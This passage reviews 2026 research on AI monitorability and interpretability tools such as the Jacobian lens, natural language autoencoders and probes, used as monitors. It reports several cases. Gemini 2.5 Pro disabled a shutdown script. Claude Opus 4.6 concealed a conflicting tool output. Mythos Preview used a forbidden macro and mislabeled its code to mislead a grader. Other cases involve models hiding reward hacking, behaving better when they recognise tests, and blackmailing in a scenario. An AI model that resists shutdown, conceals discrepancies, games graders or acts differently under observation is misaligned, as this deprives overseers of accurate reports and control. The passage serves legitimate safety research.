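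Others at OpenAI disagreed about whether readable reasoning is worth defending. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that making it a principle was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool before they have a replacement just because it will eventually fail. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind took a view similar to Shavit's. Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but called chain of thought the best current tool for safety and interpretability and rejected the idea that other interpretability methods would make losing it harmless.

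Shavit's argument is stronger as long as the alternatives remain unproven, because the Hugging Face investigation depended on written reasoning. Achiam's point matters more for planning, because if ordinary improvements in pre-training reduce monitorability, a promise to avoid looped models would slow the decline but not stop it.

In May 2026, before Astra appeared, AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* set out how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to weaken unless developers intervened. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

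UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include not only the chain of thought but also actions, outputs and any other evidence that can show whether a system is working as intended. So an agent that writes no reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions showed that it was not working as intended, as Astra's did in the honeypot test. Sandbagging is the clearest case in which actions would not show this.

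Some of the disagreement is about who should get to check. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the European AI Office. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had signed the same paper. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal grounds in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of scrutiny.

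OpenAI has committed not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give a figure for the limit or name a test for measuring it, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra's successors are to reaching it.

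## 2026: white-box methods for reasoning that is not written down

When a model works something out within its forward passes, the intermediate results exist only in its activations. In a priorities update on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave the decline in monitorability as a reason to inspect activations. A year earlier, when chains of thought were still fairly easy to read, Google DeepMind's team had changed its priorities because its most ambitious methods had produced too little of practical use.

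### Two changes of priority

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why DeepMind's team gave up its goal of reverse engineering networks almost completely. Neel Nanda said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that this goal was probably dead.

The team had already given SAEs a lower priority after its disappointing results with them. It later thought its more basic mistake was trying, for much of 2024, to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing what a given reduction in error would make possible.

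The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes. Google DeepMind calls this "method minimalism". Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They then check whether they have found anything that helps with a task.

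The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses how simple the method was. The vector was the difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and SAEs did no better.

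One of DeepMind's investigations shows how much this approach relied on readable reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. If Gemini had left that reasoning out of its text, the simplest method, reading the chain of thought, would have failed and the team would have needed a white-box method.

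Anthropic's team dropped less of its earlier work. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind of SAE in *Circuits Updates*, based on averages over a turn of conversation. But Anthropic says its interpretability researchers increasingly apply their methods to real models. According to DeepMind's post, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic typically starts with a puzzling behaviour and experiments until it understands what is going on. The group uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, whereas DeepMind's team prefers to use them throughout.

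### The Jacobian lens

Researchers used the logit lens to decode latent reasoning, but it works poorly in earlier layers, which represent concepts differently from the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this difference. Wang and Reid use the same kind of lens for looped models.

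Researchers fit the lens separately for each layer. Let hₜ be the layer's activation vector at position t, and yₛ the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one, s. The researchers calculate how a very small change in hₜ would change yₛ, which gives a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They then average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J = average of ∂yₛ/∂hₜ, over all s ≥ t and all texts

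To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the output matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J h ) )

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because the derivatives for a single text also reflect how the model uses a concept in that particular text.

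In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" immediately, and it answered 49. At the last position before the answer, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 followed some layers later, and 49 appeared only in the final layers. A chain of thought would have contained the same steps in the same order. The researchers then replaced each intermediate value with another number, one layer at a time. The answer changed only when the replacement was near the layers where the lens had shown that value.

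Other tests swapped one concept for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the prompt doesn't name. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with an equivalent one along "ant", and Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the logit lens worked much less often. Outsiders can try the method on open models through Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, where Qwen also answers the spider question without written reasoning.

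Whether a swap works depends heavily on its subject. In a broader set of 192 swaps, 42 of the 48 involving countries worked, but none of the 48 involving small numbers did. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match the number tokens. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* treats such intermediate results as steps in an ordinary computation. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass would represent 7 somewhere. The lens can be useful on that view too, which requires no comparison between models and the human mind.

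The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A few lens directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

Some computation also bypasses these directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish when asked. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use the directions the lens can read for explicit reports and flexible reasoning, and do routine work elsewhere. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not show up either, so a clean result can't prove that nothing is wrong.

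A positive result can still be informative. One test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward models used for training, and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or in the trained model when the testers used the logit lens instead. However, the testers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice them among many others.

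In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original weights every position equally, including some with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also calculates the derivatives differently and filters out words that appear for no good reason. It is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they present this as an early result.

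### Descriptions in ordinary language

A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Other methods therefore use a second language model to describe an activation in sentences.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input and ask, for example, what instructions the other model received. The oracle has to be trained on questions with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt the researchers wrote. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, see this requirement as the main weakness. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's unstated beliefs, so the oracle has to generalise to those questions from much simpler ones.

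Their alternative needs no answer key. A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description earns a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as a response to the difficulty of reading SAEs and attribution graphs, whose output doesn't explain itself.

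Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one being studied. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first train them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that led to each activation. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%.

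This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even to mean what it appears to mean. The two parts could develop a private code in which, say, paragraph order carried information. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

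A bigger problem is that the descriptions make false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which further training doesn't reduce. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes are more accurate than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any particular claim is true.

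### A discrepancy that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't report

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Its instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also told it to report results accurately.

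A monitor with access to the whole record could have spotted the mismatch between 491 and 492. But the text didn't show why Opus had given its own number, or whether it had planned to mislead the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their natural language autoencoder on the activations. Its descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and had returned to that number when it answered.

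They then checked this with attribution graphs. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem. When Opus produced its answer, its attention steps drew more strongly on the earlier result than on the tool's output. Two quite different methods therefore supported the same account of where the number came from.

The evidence about intent is weaker. Some descriptions mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

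Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to an Opus 4.6 test of the same kind and found "hiding" at the start of the tool call and "secret" just after the wrong output. They attributed "hiding" to the instruction that tool outputs were private, because the word appeared before the tool had returned anything. A reader who saw only the two words might have taken them as proof of a plan.

In a second case, from one of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and labeled its code as not using any. Its written output did not discuss a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to one and to the label as a way to mislead it.

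Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler setting with Opus 4.6 to test whether such descriptions reflect something that affects behaviour. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into vectors. When they added the difference between these vectors to the original activation, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had less effect.

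The unstated reward therefore influenced the choice of number, and the description had captured it. The experiment used a different model and an artificial prompt, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the particular reading of Mythos Preview.

### Probes as monitors

Explaining individual transcripts in this way takes too much work for everyday monitoring, but linear probes are practical if researchers have labelled examples.

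But probes can raise too many false alarms. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, they reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% at best. If one response in 500 were unsafe, a probe that caught 80% of unsafe responses and cleared 80% of safe ones would raise about 125 false alarms for every unsafe response it caught. Such a probe is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine with a slower method than for making the final decision.

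Gurnee and colleagues built such a monitor without labelled examples. It takes the Jacobian lens's average score for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracts the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe". A large positive difference suggests the model represents its situation as a test.

The researchers compared this score with natural language autoencoders on transcripts from audits of Opus 4.6. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions for unstated awareness of being tested. A randomly chosen flagged position had a higher lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

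But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored above ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, so the score only partly separated tests from real use. A score based on two words can also rise when a conversation is actually about fiction. The autoencoder method had a similar problem. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

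The strongest evidence that these representations matter comes from an intervention in the blackmail scenario described earlier. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario" from its activations, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

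### Reasoning models as investigators

Someone still has to choose which tokens to examine, interpret the results and follow up on them. Anthropic increasingly delegates this work to AI agents. An agent receives a transcript and some tools, decides which activations to look at, and writes up its conclusions with evidence. Long investigations require a model that can reason over many steps, so inference scaling has also helped models do interpretability research.

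Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a model with a hidden objective, the same kind of model that Gurnee and colleagues had examined. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. Earlier agents had needed access to the data that produced the objective, but agents with the autoencoder could succeed without it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three tools more directly. An investigator based on Opus 4.6 assessed 18 claims about what had happened inside Opus 4.6 in six transcripts. The researchers repeated each investigation ten times. A language model graded each assessment out of ten, with five points for the conclusion and five for the quality of the evidence.

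Investigators using the Jacobian lens did about as well as those using autoencoders on four of the six transcripts, but much worse on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9). They did somewhat better than investigators using SAEs on four claims and worse on one.

The comparison favours the autoencoder, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that had used it. The lens investigators could also read only one layer, although the lens is available for every layer. One of them failed on a transcript in which Opus had answered an English prompt in Russian. The investigator found no Russian words in the lens's output at the early positions and concluded that Opus did not yet represent the user as Russian, but according to the autoencoder study it already did.

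Another risk of using Opus to investigate Opus is that the investigator may share the blind spots of the model it is studying. The verbaliser may share them too, because it starts as a copy of that model. Developers could use a different model as the investigator, but few people outside the company that made a closed model have access to its activations.

### What the newer tools cost

Fitting a Jacobian lens to the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers requires one backward pass for each of the 8,192 dimensions of the final activation. The same passes supply the matrices for every layer. If each pass takes two operations per parameter per token, fitting the lens on 128,000 tokens of text takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The dictionaries needed more than 500 times as many. They also needed a label for every entry, which the lens does not because each of its directions already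 corresponds to a token.

The table gives the computation for each token examined, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and descriptions of 300 tokens.

| Method, applied to one layer | What researchers must prepare for each model | Computation per token examined, relative to one forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One vector, fitted to labelled examples | 0.0000001 |
| Jacobian lens, 100 chosen words | One matrix | 0.00001 |
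| Jacobian lens, whole vocabulary | One matrix | 0.02 |
| Million-entry dictionary | 17 billion parameters, plus labels | 0.12 |
| Natural language autoencoder | A full copy of the model and a shortened one, both trained further | 300 |

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, similarly finds that monitoring with the lens adds almost no computation to text generation when the set of directions is small. An activation oracle belongs near the bottom of the table because it also generates text, though a short answer takes fewer tokens than a full description.

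The computation needed for the lens and for dictionaries grows with model size at different rates. Fitting the lens takes computation proportional to the number of parameters times the width, so a model ten times larger needs about 22 times as much. Dictionaries of a fixed size need only 4.6 times as much, but they take far more computation to begin with and probably have to grow with the model. Researchers can also fit the lens with less computation. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough to beat the older lenses. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, estimates each matrix from 32 random projections instead of calculating it exactly, which would take 3,584 backward passes per text.

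The computation each method needs rises in proportion to the number of tokens examined. Describing every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought with an autoencoder would take 300 times the computation needed to write the chain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead sampled 50 tokens per transcript when they measured awareness of testing. Describing 50 tokens from a 10,000-token chain would take about 1.5 times the computation needed to write it, but could miss an important step.

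Examining a model's internals takes less computation when its reasoning is unwritten, because there are fewer output tokens to cover. If a model answers in 30 tokens, an autoencoder can describe all of them with less computation than the model would need to write a 10,000-token chain. Running the Jacobian lens with its whole vocabulary on all 80 layers takes only about 1.5 times the computation of the forward passes. The positions in the prompt also need checking, because models do some of their work there, and a long prompt increases the computation again. Even so, examining every layer is feasible in the cases where text monitors have the least text to check.

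### Invented explanations and missing ground truth

The main objection to ordinary-language descriptions is that some are false. Researchers can easily catch a false claim about the input by checking the input, but they have no direct way to check a claim about what the model believes, which could look just as convincing when false. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might guess what a model in that situation would be thinking and describe something that isn't in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues consider autoencoders more prone to this than the Jacobian lens, because the verbaliser and reconstructor learn together and can adapt to each other's fabrications.

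Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that researchers should use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them by other means. Their best example is the Russian response, where the descriptions suggested that Opus had fixated on the user's first language being Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. An invented explanation is unlikely to have led them to a specific error in the data.

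Because there is no ground truth, researchers also test a method by changing things that should affect the model's beliefs. If the method measures whether a model suspects it is being tested, its results should rise on evaluations, fall when prompts become more realistic, and shift when researchers apply a steering vector for test awareness. The autoencoder's results changed as expected in all three cases, even in transcripts where the model almost never mentioned a test. This is good evidence that the method tracks awareness on average, but weaker evidence about any single transcript, where a reader still has to decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

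Agreement between the lens and the autoencoder offers limited reassurance because both read the same activations. A representation of fiction or testing could trigger both even if it had no effect on what the model did.

### Does usefulness displace understanding?

One reader of DeepMind's post objected to the research programme on the grounds that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to justify their work by predicting its uses. Researchers who must show progress on a task within weeks may never attempt anything comparable. Work on activations also takes more effort than prompting, so it may survive only where it beats prompting on some measure. Researchers could then abandon a project that was helping them learn how models compute.

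DeepMind's team agrees that some of the field should pursue basic science, though its members disagree about how much. But it thinks curiosity already draws more researchers to such work than its value justifies, so it encourages more researchers to take the pragmatic approach. The two-week limit is meant to make a team decide whether to continue, and a team that still has promising ideas can do so.

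The team also argues that a task can measure understanding directly. For example, in an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden goal and another has to find it. A researcher who claims to understand a mechanism can test that claim by predicting how the model will behave in a new situation. The team says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious reverse engineering if it verifiably worked on an important task.

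The Jacobian lens gives both sides some support. The paper that introduced it is mainly about a scientific question, whether language models have anything like the shared workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. Researchers following DeepMind's guidelines might not have chosen that question, yet it led to one of the auditing tools that need the least compute. But the paper's case for using the lens in audits depends on the kind of test that DeepMind recommends, including a comparison with simpler lenses and a test on a model whose hidden objective was already known.
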